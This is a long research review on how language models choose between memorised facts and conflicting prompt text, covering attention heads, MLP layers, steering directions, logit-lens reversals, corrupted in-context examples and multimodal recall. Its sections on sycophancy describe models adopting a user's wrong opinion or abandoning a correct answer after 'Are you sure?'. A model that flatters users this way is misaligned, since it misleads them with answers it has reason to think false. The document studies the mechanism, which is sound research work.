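In Jin and colleagues' experiments, MLP layers mattered mostly before the two answers competed. Zeroing them in the early layers of GPT-2 XL greatly changed the probability of the answer, but zeroing them in the late layers had little or no effect. The final answer also ranked first far more often in the output of an attention block alone than in the output of an MLP layer alone. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, except that here the attention heads may carry either answer to the end of the prompt.

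*ReDeEP* (2024) gives MLP layers a more direct role. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Models sometimes make claims that the documents don't support. According to the summary in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), *ReDeEP* traces these errors to two mechanisms. Copying heads attend to the right passage but fail to carry its content into the answer, and certain MLP layers add so much stored knowledge that it outweighs the passage.

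*ReDeEP* scores each mechanism, one for the use of the prompt and one for the use of stored knowledge, and combines the scores in a regression that predicts whether an answer contains an unsupported claim. On two datasets, this detected more errors than methods that focus on one source. Using both scores helps because a model can repeat what a document says and also know it already, so heavy use of stored knowledge isn't necessarily a sign of error. However, predicting errors doesn't show that either mechanism caused them.

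*ReDeEP*'s results may differ from Jin and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Jin and colleagues' models had to supply a capital after one short sentence, while *ReDeEP* studied answers that draw on retrieved documents. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that MLP layers don't always support the stored answer. After a false paragraph, removing nearly any MLP layer made the stored answer more likely, whereas removing a layer that supported it would have made it less likely. The damage described above may explain some of this increase.

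*Three Regimes* cites the same two mechanisms, weak copying and strong stored knowledge, to explain why adding text to a prompt can stop a model from giving an answer it has stored. This seems backwards, since both would make the model more likely to answer from memory.

### A single direction that controls the answer

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a switch instead of sorting components. They gave the model a false context, such as "The capital of France is London", a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. Only the instruction changed between the paired prompts, so any difference inside the model must come from it.

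They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task with 2,048 examples and counted a question as correct only if the model gave "Paris" under one instruction and "London" under the other. The fine-tuned model got about 90% of the questions in its own domain correct.

The researchers then saved the outputs of the attention blocks at the last token under one instruction and inserted them into a run with the other instruction. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But when they switched the model to follow the context, "London" had a low probability until after layer 24. The earlier layers seem to carry the choice of source, and later layers use it to load the answer. The model could not produce either answer without the attention block in layer 24, and the researchers suspect that this block loads the answer from whichever source was chosen.

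To isolate the choice, they looked for a single direction $u$ in the residual stream after layer 16. A direction is a vector of length 1, and the stream's coordinate along it is the number $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the stream at the last token. They trained $u$ so that swapping this one number between the two runs would swap the answers. They could then drop the instruction and set the coordinate to a chosen value $c$:

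$$\tilde h = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u$$

If the coordinate is 2 and the researcher wants −6, the formula subtracts $8u$ from the vector, which changes only that coordinate. A value of 6 made the model follow the context, and −6 made it follow its memory.

When the coordinate was set by hand and no instruction was given, the fine-tuned model answered 83% of the questions correctly both from context and from memory, compared with 95% when it received instructions. Using the same direction in the version of Llama that had not learned the task gave 73%, well above what instructions achieved. The direction also worked in the base model when the prompt contained examples of the task, but failed completely without them. Minder and colleagues found a direction with the same function in Gemma-2 9B and in Mistral 7B. They conclude that a single, fundamental subspace governs the choice between context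 and memory.

Training $u$ to flip the answer could, however, pick out one of the normally dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues warned about. But across versions of Llama, models did better on the task when the two instructions produced more clearly different coordinates, with a correlation of 0.908. This is good evidence that the models themselves use the direction to carry the instruction. Minder and colleagues also found that steering works best when the model can copy the answer straight from the context, and less well when it has to reason from a false premise, so the direction may control copying more than it controls overall reliance on the context.

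*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) controls whether a model uses its memory or the prompt by changing several features at once. Its method, SpARE, uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. SpARE identifies the features linked to each behaviour, then adds those for the desired behaviour and removes the others.

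SpARE controlled both kinds of answer better than earlier methods that edit activations. It also outperformed contrastive decoding, which adjusts the final probabilities instead, especially in making models use their memory. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a gain of 10% over the activation methods and 15% over contrastive decoding. It also reports that signals of a conflict appear in the middle layers, broadly where Minder and colleagues found their direction. SpARE's success with a set of features doesn't rule out a single underlying switch, but it shows that a model can have more than one useful point of control.

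### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found in *To Copy or Not to Copy* that pushing a model toward one answer is not as easy as pushing it toward the other, a difference we might not expect if one switch decided every contest. They studied two models with 2 billion parameters, Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma-2B, and the smaller OLMo-2-1B. For each fact they wrote two sentences. One makes a false claim about the subject, such as that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, and the other only mentions the false answer in an unrelated statement about gardening.

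At each layer, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of sentence from the average for the other. Adding a multiple of this vector should make the model treat the context as irrelevant and answer "Antarctica" from memory. Subtracting a multiple should make it treat even a vague mention as relevant and copy it.

To induce copying, the researchers subtracted 3 times the vector. This worked whether they applied it at the subject, the false answer or the last token, and barely affected fluency. To restore recall after a confident false claim, they had to add 30 times the vector. This worked only at the false answer and made the text noticeably less fluent. Adding it at the last token reduced copying but didn't bring back the true answer, perhaps because the model had already incorporated the false claim.

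"Easier" here means a smaller intervention, more places to apply it and less damage, not a higher success rate. On one set of questions, steering Gemma2-2B towards recall produced the true answer up to 66% of the time, while steering it towards copying reached 34%. One passage in the paper instead gives 34% as the rate of recall before steering. OLMo-2-1B reached only 25% and 15%.

The sizes of the two interventions are also hard to compare. The researchers computed a separate vector for every layer and had to intervene in earlier layers for recall than for copying, so a factor of 30 isn't necessarily ten times as strong as a factor of 3. The two tests used different contexts. The instructions also told the models to copy the answer from the context whenever it appeared there, which could make copying easier to trigger. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have shaped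 their results.

In Gemma2-2B, the recall intervention weakened the model's attention to the false answer in later layers and strengthened its attention to the subject. The probability then moved from the copied answer to the remembered one. The MLP layers contributed slightly more afterwards, but the evidence for this was weak. This looks like the competition Jin and colleagues described, in which the last position reads both the subject and the false answer, and weakening one source lets the other determine the prediction.

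Yu and colleagues also found copying easier to strengthen than memory, but Jin and colleagues' pruning was slightly better at restoring memory than at strengthening copying. Which is easier may therefore depend on the method of intervention. Adding a vector at the false answer has to undo copying without damaging the rest of the computation, whereas pruning can remove the heads that copy.

### How a switch can coexist with heads that change sides

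Minder and colleagues' direction is compatible with Li and colleagues' heads that change sides. A later head could read the direction from the residual stream and write the copied answer when the coordinate is high and the recalled answer when it is low, so it would change sides whenever the switch moved. The attention block in layer 24 may work this way. In Li and colleagues' small model, the second head likewise recalls or copies depending on the marks left by the first.

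Both results contradict the strong version of Jin and colleagues' view, in which each important head serves only one source. A weaker version still holds, since some heads support the same answer across many prompts. These heads are useful for controlling a model.

The claim that there is only one switch has less support. Minder and colleagues steer successfully at the last token, where Farahani and colleagues could not restore recall. Differences in models, prompts and vectors may explain the conflicting results, but they suggest that a method that works in one setting may not have found the point that decides the answer in general. Anything that weakens copying early enough should change the answer, so many directions may work as a switch.

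Steering also shows only that a direction *can* settle the contest. Minder and colleagues trained theirs on prompts with an explicit instruction, such as "ignore the context", and the iPhone prompt has none. Without one, the coordinate along that direction might sit at a middling value while both pathways write to the residual stream, and the answer with the larger total would win. This is closer to what Ortu and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small, where the false answer's lead grew gradually over many layers.

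Researchers could test this by recording the coordinate on prompts without instructions and checking whether it predicts the answer before either answer appears in the residual stream. They could then hold the coordinate fixed and change something that normally affects the outcome, for example by replacing a false sentence with a false paragraph. If the model's answers still changed, something other than the switch would be at least partly determining them.

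## What makes a model follow its memory or the prompt?

Replacing a false sentence with a false paragraph is only one way to change which answer wins. Researchers have tried many others, usually by editing the prompt and counting how often the model gives each answer. This doesn't require access to activations, so some of the evidence comes from commercial models whose attention heads outside researchers can't examine. Any explanation of how the mechanisms compete inside the network has to account for these results.

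### One false document in different situations

Some studies find that models rely on what they learned in training, and others find that they follow whatever the prompt contains. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, argues that the studies disagree because they test models in different situations, or regimes. In single-source updating, the model sees one document and a question, and the quality of the document should matter most. In competitive integration, the model's own answer is also in play, for example because the model gave it earlier in the conversation, and the outcome should depend mainly on how well the model learned the fact. In task-appropriate selection, the instructions specify which source to use.

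The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer. The last column comes from a separate run with 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
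| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The models' lack of knowledge explains only part of the first column. Without a document, they answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so on many questions they had no correct memory for the false document to contradict. But in another version, where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the document in the same message, GPT-5.5 adopted the document's wrong answer on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong.

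The reminder had little effect on the three closed models (Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini). Claude and GPT-5.5 kept their answers more often when the answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own previous reply. This version also introduced the document with the words "New source disagrees", so announcing the conflict may explain part of the difference.

How well the model knew the fact then made a clear difference. GPT-5.5 gave up its answer on 94.6% of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, but on 71.0% of questions about the most viewed. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek showed similar gaps, while Gemini showed almost none. DeepSeek's 53.4% makes it seem to have kept its answer more often than it did, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer and only about a fifth kept the original one.

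Instructions had the largest effect. When the researcher told the models to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time. When the researcher told them that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, the rate at which they followed the document fell by 29 to 94 percentage points. The published rates for this condition apparently leave out replies that gave neither answer. The preprint's breakdown by page views implies lower rates, from 5% to 63% of all questions.

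The experiment never varied the quality of the document, so the claim that quality decides the single-source case rests on older studies.

### Phrasing, repetition and unrelated text

Fouilhé and colleagues varied the text around the false statement. Besides the capitals task, they used questions about athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, and company founders and headquarters. They gave all 31 open models plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive.

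The phrasing of the query had the largest effect. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt ended with a question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.1% to 95.2%. For GPT-2 models, it changed by only 7 to 16 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the maximum effect of phrasing as 80 points, but the results section reports 95.

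All 31 models gave the false answer more often when the false sentence was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. This was the most consistent effect in the study. The median increase was 19 points, and the largest was 57, in the base version of Qwen3-8B.

Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 93% of the time instead of 29%, but Ministral-3 3B gave it 39 percentage points less often. Moving the biology text before the false statement, so that the statement came just before the question, lowered Pythia-2.8B's rate from 93% to 41%. The researchers point out that a simple account of induction heads would predict an increase, since the statement to copy was now closer.

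They also edited the false statement and checked whether each Pythia model gave the true or the false capital a higher probability. Stating the false sentence twice made every model favour the false capital on 85% to 97% of the prompts. Inserting "not", as in "The capital of Poland is not London", barely affected the smallest model, which favoured the false capital on 96% of the prompts before and 97% after. In Pythia-12B the rate fell from 51% to 9%.

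Post-training also changed the balance, but in different directions. The instruction-trained Ministral-3 models gave the remembered capital 41 percentage points more often than their base versions, while the Ministral-3 reasoning models gave it 14 points less often. Qwen3's post-training lowered the rate by 10 points. These figures may not reflect how the chat and reasoning models behave in normal use, because the researchers left out the chat formatting and limited replies to ten tokens.

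### When Python no longer has a function

Most of this evidence concerns answers of a word or two. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts in programming, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to solve short Python problems and noted which functions and operators it used. They then gave it the same problems again, each with a statement that Python had removed one of those functions or operators.

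The models usually ignored the statement. The 8B model still used the removed function in 83% of its programs, and a removed operator in 89%. Larger models avoided removed functions more often, at 5%, 16% and 17% from smallest to largest. The trend was the reverse when the same researchers tested capitals, where the 1B model repeated the false capital 48% of the time and the 8B model less than 1%. The paper's conclusion that larger models rely more on memory therefore doesn't hold for its own programming results.

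One likely reason is that avoiding a function takes more skill than repeating a city. The model has to find another way to solve the problem, and it can't copy one from the statement, which names only the function to avoid. Bae and colleagues also tried naming a replacement that worked identically. The 8B model used the replacement in about 39% of its programs, but about a third of those also called the old function. The 1B model used the replacement in only 6%.

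### How earlier studies reached opposite conclusions

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and swapped it for another name or number. They mostly tested T5 models that they had fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. They measured how often a model kept the original answer with the memorisation ratio

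$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies giving the original answer and $p_s$ the share giving the substitute. The ratio was 29.5% on questions the model had seen in fine-tuning, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. It rose above 50% in the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, on familiar questions. So the stubbornness came largely from answers the models had memorised during fine-tuning.

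In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that swapping a name in a passage makes it too easy for a model to dismiss. One passage altered this way describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. They had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting the false answer, and tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. When these passages were the only evidence, ChatGPT kept its own answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. When given one passage supporting each answer, GPT-4 chose its remembered answer 65% of the time, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias.

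*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan et al., 2024) showed that a prompt can suppress a known answer without contradicting that answer. The researchers tested six models, each only on facts it had already recalled correctly, with irrelevant information added to the prompt and "unknown" offered as an option. On one dataset, five of the models answered "unknown" to roughly half of the questions or more, although the instructions told them to use their own knowledge too. OpenAI's o1 did so for only 6%. When the researchers told the models to state what they knew first, the rate fell below 5% for all six.

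*Three Regimes* illustrates this finding with a passage about medieval poetry placed before a question about a film. But Cheng and colleagues used irrelevant information of the same kind as the answer. For a question about someone's occupation, for example, they supplied other people's occupations, which a model could more easily treat as relevant than a passage about poetry. In their tests, irrelevant information also suppressed memory less than contradictory information did.

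### Weighing evidence or reacting to wording

Some of these results resemble how a reader weighs evidence, considering how reliable each source is and how confident they are in what they already know. Models keep their original answers more often for famous facts than for obscure ones. When Longpre and colleagues made absurd substitutions, replacing a number or date with a name, their models kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Llama 4 Maverick rejected a few chronologically impossible documents, including one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

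There are simpler explanations for both patterns. In Li and colleagues' small theoretical model, a strongly stored answer wins because it adds more to the output, without any estimate of the document's reliability. If some heads promote every answer of the right type, as Chughtai and colleagues found, they would not promote a name given in place of a date, so the stored answer would override it more easily. Nobody has tested whether this explains Longpre and colleagues' result. The impossible documents are also weak evidence, since Llama 4 Maverick could already correctly answer most of the questions on which it rejected the document.

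Experiments that vary models' training give better evidence that models learn something about reliability. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained with passages that often lacked the answer later relied more on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise reports that reliance on memory rises as the retrieved passages contain the answer less often. These models adjust to the quality of their evidence, at least on average, but this is not the same as judging whether a particular passage is trustworthy.

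The effect of repetition is hard to explain as weighing evidence, because a second copy of the same sentence adds no information. The copy does give induction heads another place to copy from, which could explain why repetition had such a large effect on the Pythia models. The order of passages shouldn't matter much either if a model is weighing evidence, but Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% when it came second. GPT-4 barely reacted to the order (61% and 63%), so not all models are this sensitive to it.

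A model may follow a fluent passage because it is coherent, but such a passage is also longer and usually mentions the false answer several times, as Li and colleagues' paragraph about Beijing did. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Fouilhé and colleagues compared a coherent passage with an incoherent one that repeated the answer equally often, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from coherence.

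Bae and colleagues found that attributing a false claim to an authority did not consistently make models more likely to repeat it, although it should if models weigh sources. When the false capital was attributed to an announcement by the country's president, the 1B model repeated it 17% of the time, down from 48%, and the 8B model never did. On a harder task about Olympic gold medallists, an announcement from the head of the Olympic committee raised the 3B model's rate from 95% to almost 100% but lowered the 8B model's from 77% to 74%. The announcement also changes the wording of the claim, which may affect these models' answers more than the source does.

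The effect of "not" suggests that sensitivity to meaning grows with size, at least among the Pythia models. Larger models can still be very sensitive to phrasing, as Qwen3-32B shows, but this may not be a mistake. "Of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge, whereas a question straight after a statement looks like a reading test. With the plain-text prompts, the model's task is also to predict a likely continuation, and a text that has just claimed London is Poland's capital may well repeat the claim.

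A model most clearly has a good reason to switch between its memory and the prompt when task instructions call for it, but the researcher supplies that reason. In the condition where GPT-5.5 mostly rejected the document, the prompt both warned of errors and told the model not to use the document. The model may have trusted the document less, or it may just have followed the instruction.

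## Does a model reach one answer midway and then override it?

Counting a model's answers shows which source won, but not how it won. The false answer may have led from the start, or the right answer may have led for part of the forward pass until later layers reversed the lead. The second case would be an override, and it would leave a recognisable trace. Let $z_\ell$ be the score that the logit lens gives a word after layer $\ell$, and take the margin

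$$m_\ell = z_\ell(\text{right}) - z_\ell(\text{wrong})$$

In an override, the margin is positive in the middle layers and negative at the end. In a 30-layer model, "Apple" might lead "Google" by 3 after layer 15 and trail by 2 at the output, because the later layers shifted the margin by 5 toward "Google". Ortu and colleagues saw no such reversal in GPT-2 small on the iPhone prompts.

### Stopping the network early

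Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, did find a reversal. They tested 11 models, with up to 20 billion parameters, on 14 text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained up to 40 labeled examples, followed by a new text to classify. The labels were correct in one version of the prompts and consistently wrong in the other, where, for instance, every positive review was labeled "Negative" and every negative review "Positive".

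GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after 40 examples with wrong labels than after 40 with right ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples gave to that kind of text, so the drop wasn't just confusion.

The researchers then used the logit lens to read an answer after every layer. At first, accuracy rose in much the same way whether the labels in the prompt were correct or incorrect. From what they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but declined with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two of the tasks. Halawi and colleagues call the decline overthinking, since a network that stopped earlier would do better.

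They also zeroed different parts of the later layers (those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX). The table shows average accuracy after wrong labels, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Unmodified | Late attention heads zeroed | Late MLP layers zeroed | All late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
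| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

Removing GPT-J's later layers raised its accuracy by 10 points, so on at least a tenth of the prompts the answer read out at layer 16 was right and the final answer was wrong. Most of the gain came from removing the attention heads. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, no intervention changed accuracy by more than the standard error.

Even in GPT-J, the reversal explains less than half of the damage from wrong labels. When it stopped at layer 16, the model scored 64.0% with right labels and 16 points less with wrong labels. The final gap was 28 points, so more than half of it existed before the layers that the researchers removed.

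To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text. If $a_h(y_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the label of example $i$, and there are $C$ possible labels, the head's score is

$$\mathrm{PM}_h = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_h(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_h(y_i)$$

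The researchers calculated the scores on a toy task whose examples labeled vegetables such as tomato and kale "sport". When the new item is "beet", a high-scoring head attends to those "sport" labels. The researchers call such heads false induction heads if they also raise the model's score for the label they attend to. Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real tasks. It lowered accuracy only slightly when the labels were right, and zeroing five random heads barely reduced the gap.

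### What the midway answer might be

A right answer in the middle layers may be a step toward the wrong one. To give "beet" the false label that the examples call for, the network first has to work out that a beet belongs with tomatoes and kale. The lens may be picking up this information about the true class.

The task in *Overthinking the Truth* closely resembles off-by-one addition, where examples such as "1+1=3" teach a model to add one to every sum. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) finds that models handle both tasks in two steps, and the second step uses the result of the first. A lens that shows the true sum midway is therefore showing an intermediate result, not a conclusion the model later abandons.

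Ordinary recall produces the same kind of lens reading. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, applied the lens to prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". After layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the country's name was more probable than the capital's, with a probability of up to about 50%. The capital overtook it in layer 10. The network had moved "France" to the last position, where a later layer could turn it into "Paris", so the early lead is not a sign that the model first answered that France is its own capital.

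The midway answer may also be little more than a guess. Several of the 14 tasks have only two labels, so a guess is often right, and accuracy counts a narrow lead the same as a wide one. But Halawi and colleagues showed that the midway answer draws on what the model learned in training. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one sentiment task, stopping the model early after wrongly labeled examples no longer beat chance. Given this result, the midway answer could be a recalled answer that later layers override, but it could also be an intermediate step.

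The lens itself is less likely to be the cause, at least of the broad pattern. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with their tuned lens and found overthinking in further models, including a small version of BLOOM. But either lens can miss a contribution. In GPT-2 small, applying the lens to layer 10's MLP output alone gives both the country and the capital a probability of about zero, yet adding that output to the residual stream puts the capital ahead. The output is nearly at right angles to both words' directions, but it tilts slightly away from the country and towards the capital, and this tilt is what matters. For this reason, Lv and colleagues advise caution when applying the lens to single components.

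### A late drop without a rival

The right answer can also lose probability in the last layers when the prompt contains nothing false. Lv and colleagues found this on 225 prompts about capitals. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, most attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them write common words such as "and" and "a" into the stream. The last MLP layer then moves the stream towards an average of the vocabulary weighted by word frequency. Both effects lower the capital's probability.

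Lv and colleagues stopped the heads from attending to earlier tokens and subtracted their estimate of the constant part of the MLP layer's output. The capital's final probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They found the same decline in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and suggest that it guards against overconfidence, as copy suppression also seems to do. They call their account of the MLP layer anecdotal because they could test it only in the GPT-2 family.

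Heads L10H7 and L11H10 also appear here. They mainly lower the score of the country's name, which is already in the prompt. Blocking them raised the capital's probability only slightly. The last layer lowers that probability by other means.

A researcher who tracks only the probability of "Apple" could mistake this damping for an override. The margin between the rivals is a better measure because it stays the same when damping lowers both words in proportion. The accuracy that Halawi and colleagues measured depends on how the labels compare, so general damping is unlikely to explain their result.

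### One wrong example among eight

In the classification tasks, the wrong labels contradicted something the model had learned in training. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) used two tasks that models can do only by learning from the examples in the prompt. The model has to either infer which arithmetic operation the examples use or learn invented words for real things. The researchers tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on prompts with up to eight examples, one of them corrupted.

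A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When it changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer used the corrupted example's operation 81% of the time. The position of the corrupted example also mattered, though every example carries equal evidence.

Probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, could detect both the right rule and the corrupted one in the early and middle layers. The logit lens gave almost no probability to either rule there, and both gained probability together in the late layers. By the final layer, the right rule had an average probability of 39% and the corrupted rule 22%. The right rule was ahead in every layer where either had more than a negligible probability, so on average it didn't lead midway and then lose. Reversals could still have occurred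 on prompts the model got wrong, because these figures are averages.

Jiao and colleagues divide the process into two phases and link each to a set of heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, bring the conflict into the computation. They attend heavily to particular positions in the list of examples, and their output changes sharply when the example there is wrong. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, favor the right rule over the wrong one much less when one example is corrupted. The researchers attribute the poor resolution of the conflict to these heads.

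Ablating eight vulnerability heads improved Llama-3.2-3B's performance on corrupted prompts by 11% in relative terms, and ablating five susceptible heads improved Qwen3-0.6B's by 10%. Ablating random heads made the models worse. But no ablation improved Qwen3-4B by more than 2%, so the identified heads explain little of that model's errors. Removing vulnerability heads also made some late heads less susceptible, which supports the idea that the first phase feeds the second.

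### When a user states a wrong opinion

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, seems a natural case of override when the model accepts a false opinion on a question it otherwise answers correctly. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with around 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The user's claims of expertise made little difference.

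In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference among the options in the first ten layers. When the prompt contained no opinion, the right answer then pulled ahead. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19, and the right answer never gained a strong lead. Wang and colleagues describe this as learned knowledge being overridden, but their curves show that a preference for the right answer never formed.

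They also swapped activations between runs with and without an opinion, which changed many answers in both directions. For Llama, they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer. Replacing the nearly finished output is bound to affect the answer, so this swap doesn't show where the opinion took effect.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, located the effect more precisely. They used questions that the model answers correctly without an opinion and wrongly with one, and built a third version that has no opinion but swaps the letters of two options. In that version the right letter changes, say from D to B, although the model still chooses the same answer. They then replaced the last position's vector, one layer at a time, with its value from the plain run. If $\Delta$ is the logit of the letter that wins in the plain run minus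 the logit of the letter that wins in the changed run, the recovery at layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the vector in the letter-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, where the network starts to write an answer at the last position. In the opinion run, the value began to rise around layer 12. So the user's opinion had reached the last position about five layers before any answer did, in a form the logit lens can't show.

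Later heads then retrieve the user's answer instead of the right one. Probes could read the right answer from these heads' output when the prompt didn't include the user's opinion, and the user's answer when it did. Chen and colleagues also found earlier heads that carry the user's opinion. Removing a few of these in Llama eliminated most of the agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

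These heads do more than copy. Eight of the ten strongest also ranked in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without using any of its words, and the heads scored low on tests for induction. When a user proposes an answer, then, that opinion affects the model's computation before the right answer has formed.

### Text arrives in time, images do not

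The order can also be reversed, with the model recalling the stored fact before the false statement has any influence on it. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested models that accept both text and images. Each prompt made a false claim in text, for example about which country a building is in. It then named the building or showed a picture of it, and asked for the fact in question. They used only facts that the model could recall when nothing contradicted them.

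Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% when it showed a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the remembered artist of an artwork 4% of the time when the prompt named the work and 52% when it showed a picture. This gap varied a lot between models. It was almost absent in Gemma-3-27B, and Ministral-3-8B gave the remembered country 89% of the time even when the prompt named the building.

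Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the name to the false statement in the early layers, which moved the models strongly towards the remembered answer. The MLP layers supply stored facts at the subject's name. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the outputs of these layers held at their values from the unblocked run, most of the shift disappeared. Reading the false statement therefore weakens what the MLP layers add. Blocking attention changed little with pictures.

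The researchers propose that a network needs more layers to turn a picture into something that matches a name in the text, and that by then the MLP layers have already supplied the stored facts. To test this, they saved the picture's vectors from a late layer of a run without the false statement and inserted them at the first layer of a run with it. Remembered answers fell nearly to the rate for named subjects. Conversely, when the false statement referred to "the entity pictured" instead of using the name, models gave the remembered answer more often for subjects named in the question.

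When a building is named, the false statement acts while the network is still recalling the fact, so there may be no fully retrieved answer to override. A picture of the building is a better test case for a late override, because later layers can still read the false statement after the network has recalled the fact. In several of these models, the remembered answer still often survived.

### Lowering the right answer directly

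Some prompts do seem to make a model suppress a correct answer. Chen and colleagues studied cases where a model answered a question correctly, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer. This reply gives the network no alternative answer to retrieve. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Some of the others encoded the original correct answer after the user's reply, and restoring their earlier output moved the model back towards that answer.

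The researchers concluded that these heads suppress the right answer. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because a probe that reads an answer from a head's output doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers that answer's score. The right answer also came from an earlier reply that was already in the prompt, so the model gave it and moved away from it in separate forward passes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, measured how strongly banning a correct answer suppresses it. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a factual statement truthfully in one word, but banned one word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the banned word was either "California" or a wrong answer such as "Florida". They used only facts the model could complete correctly. Banning the correct answer reduced the odds of the model giving it by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with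 banning a wrong one.

They split the model's final vector into 1,057 components, consisting of 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the starting vector. Then they took the run with the irrelevant ban and replaced one component's output at a time with its output from the run that banned the right answer. Write $r_i$ for component $i$'s output in the first run, $r_i'$ for its output in the second, and $\mathrm{LO}$ for the log-odds of the right answer against all other words together. The component's effect is the average over prompts of

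$$\mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i' + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)$$

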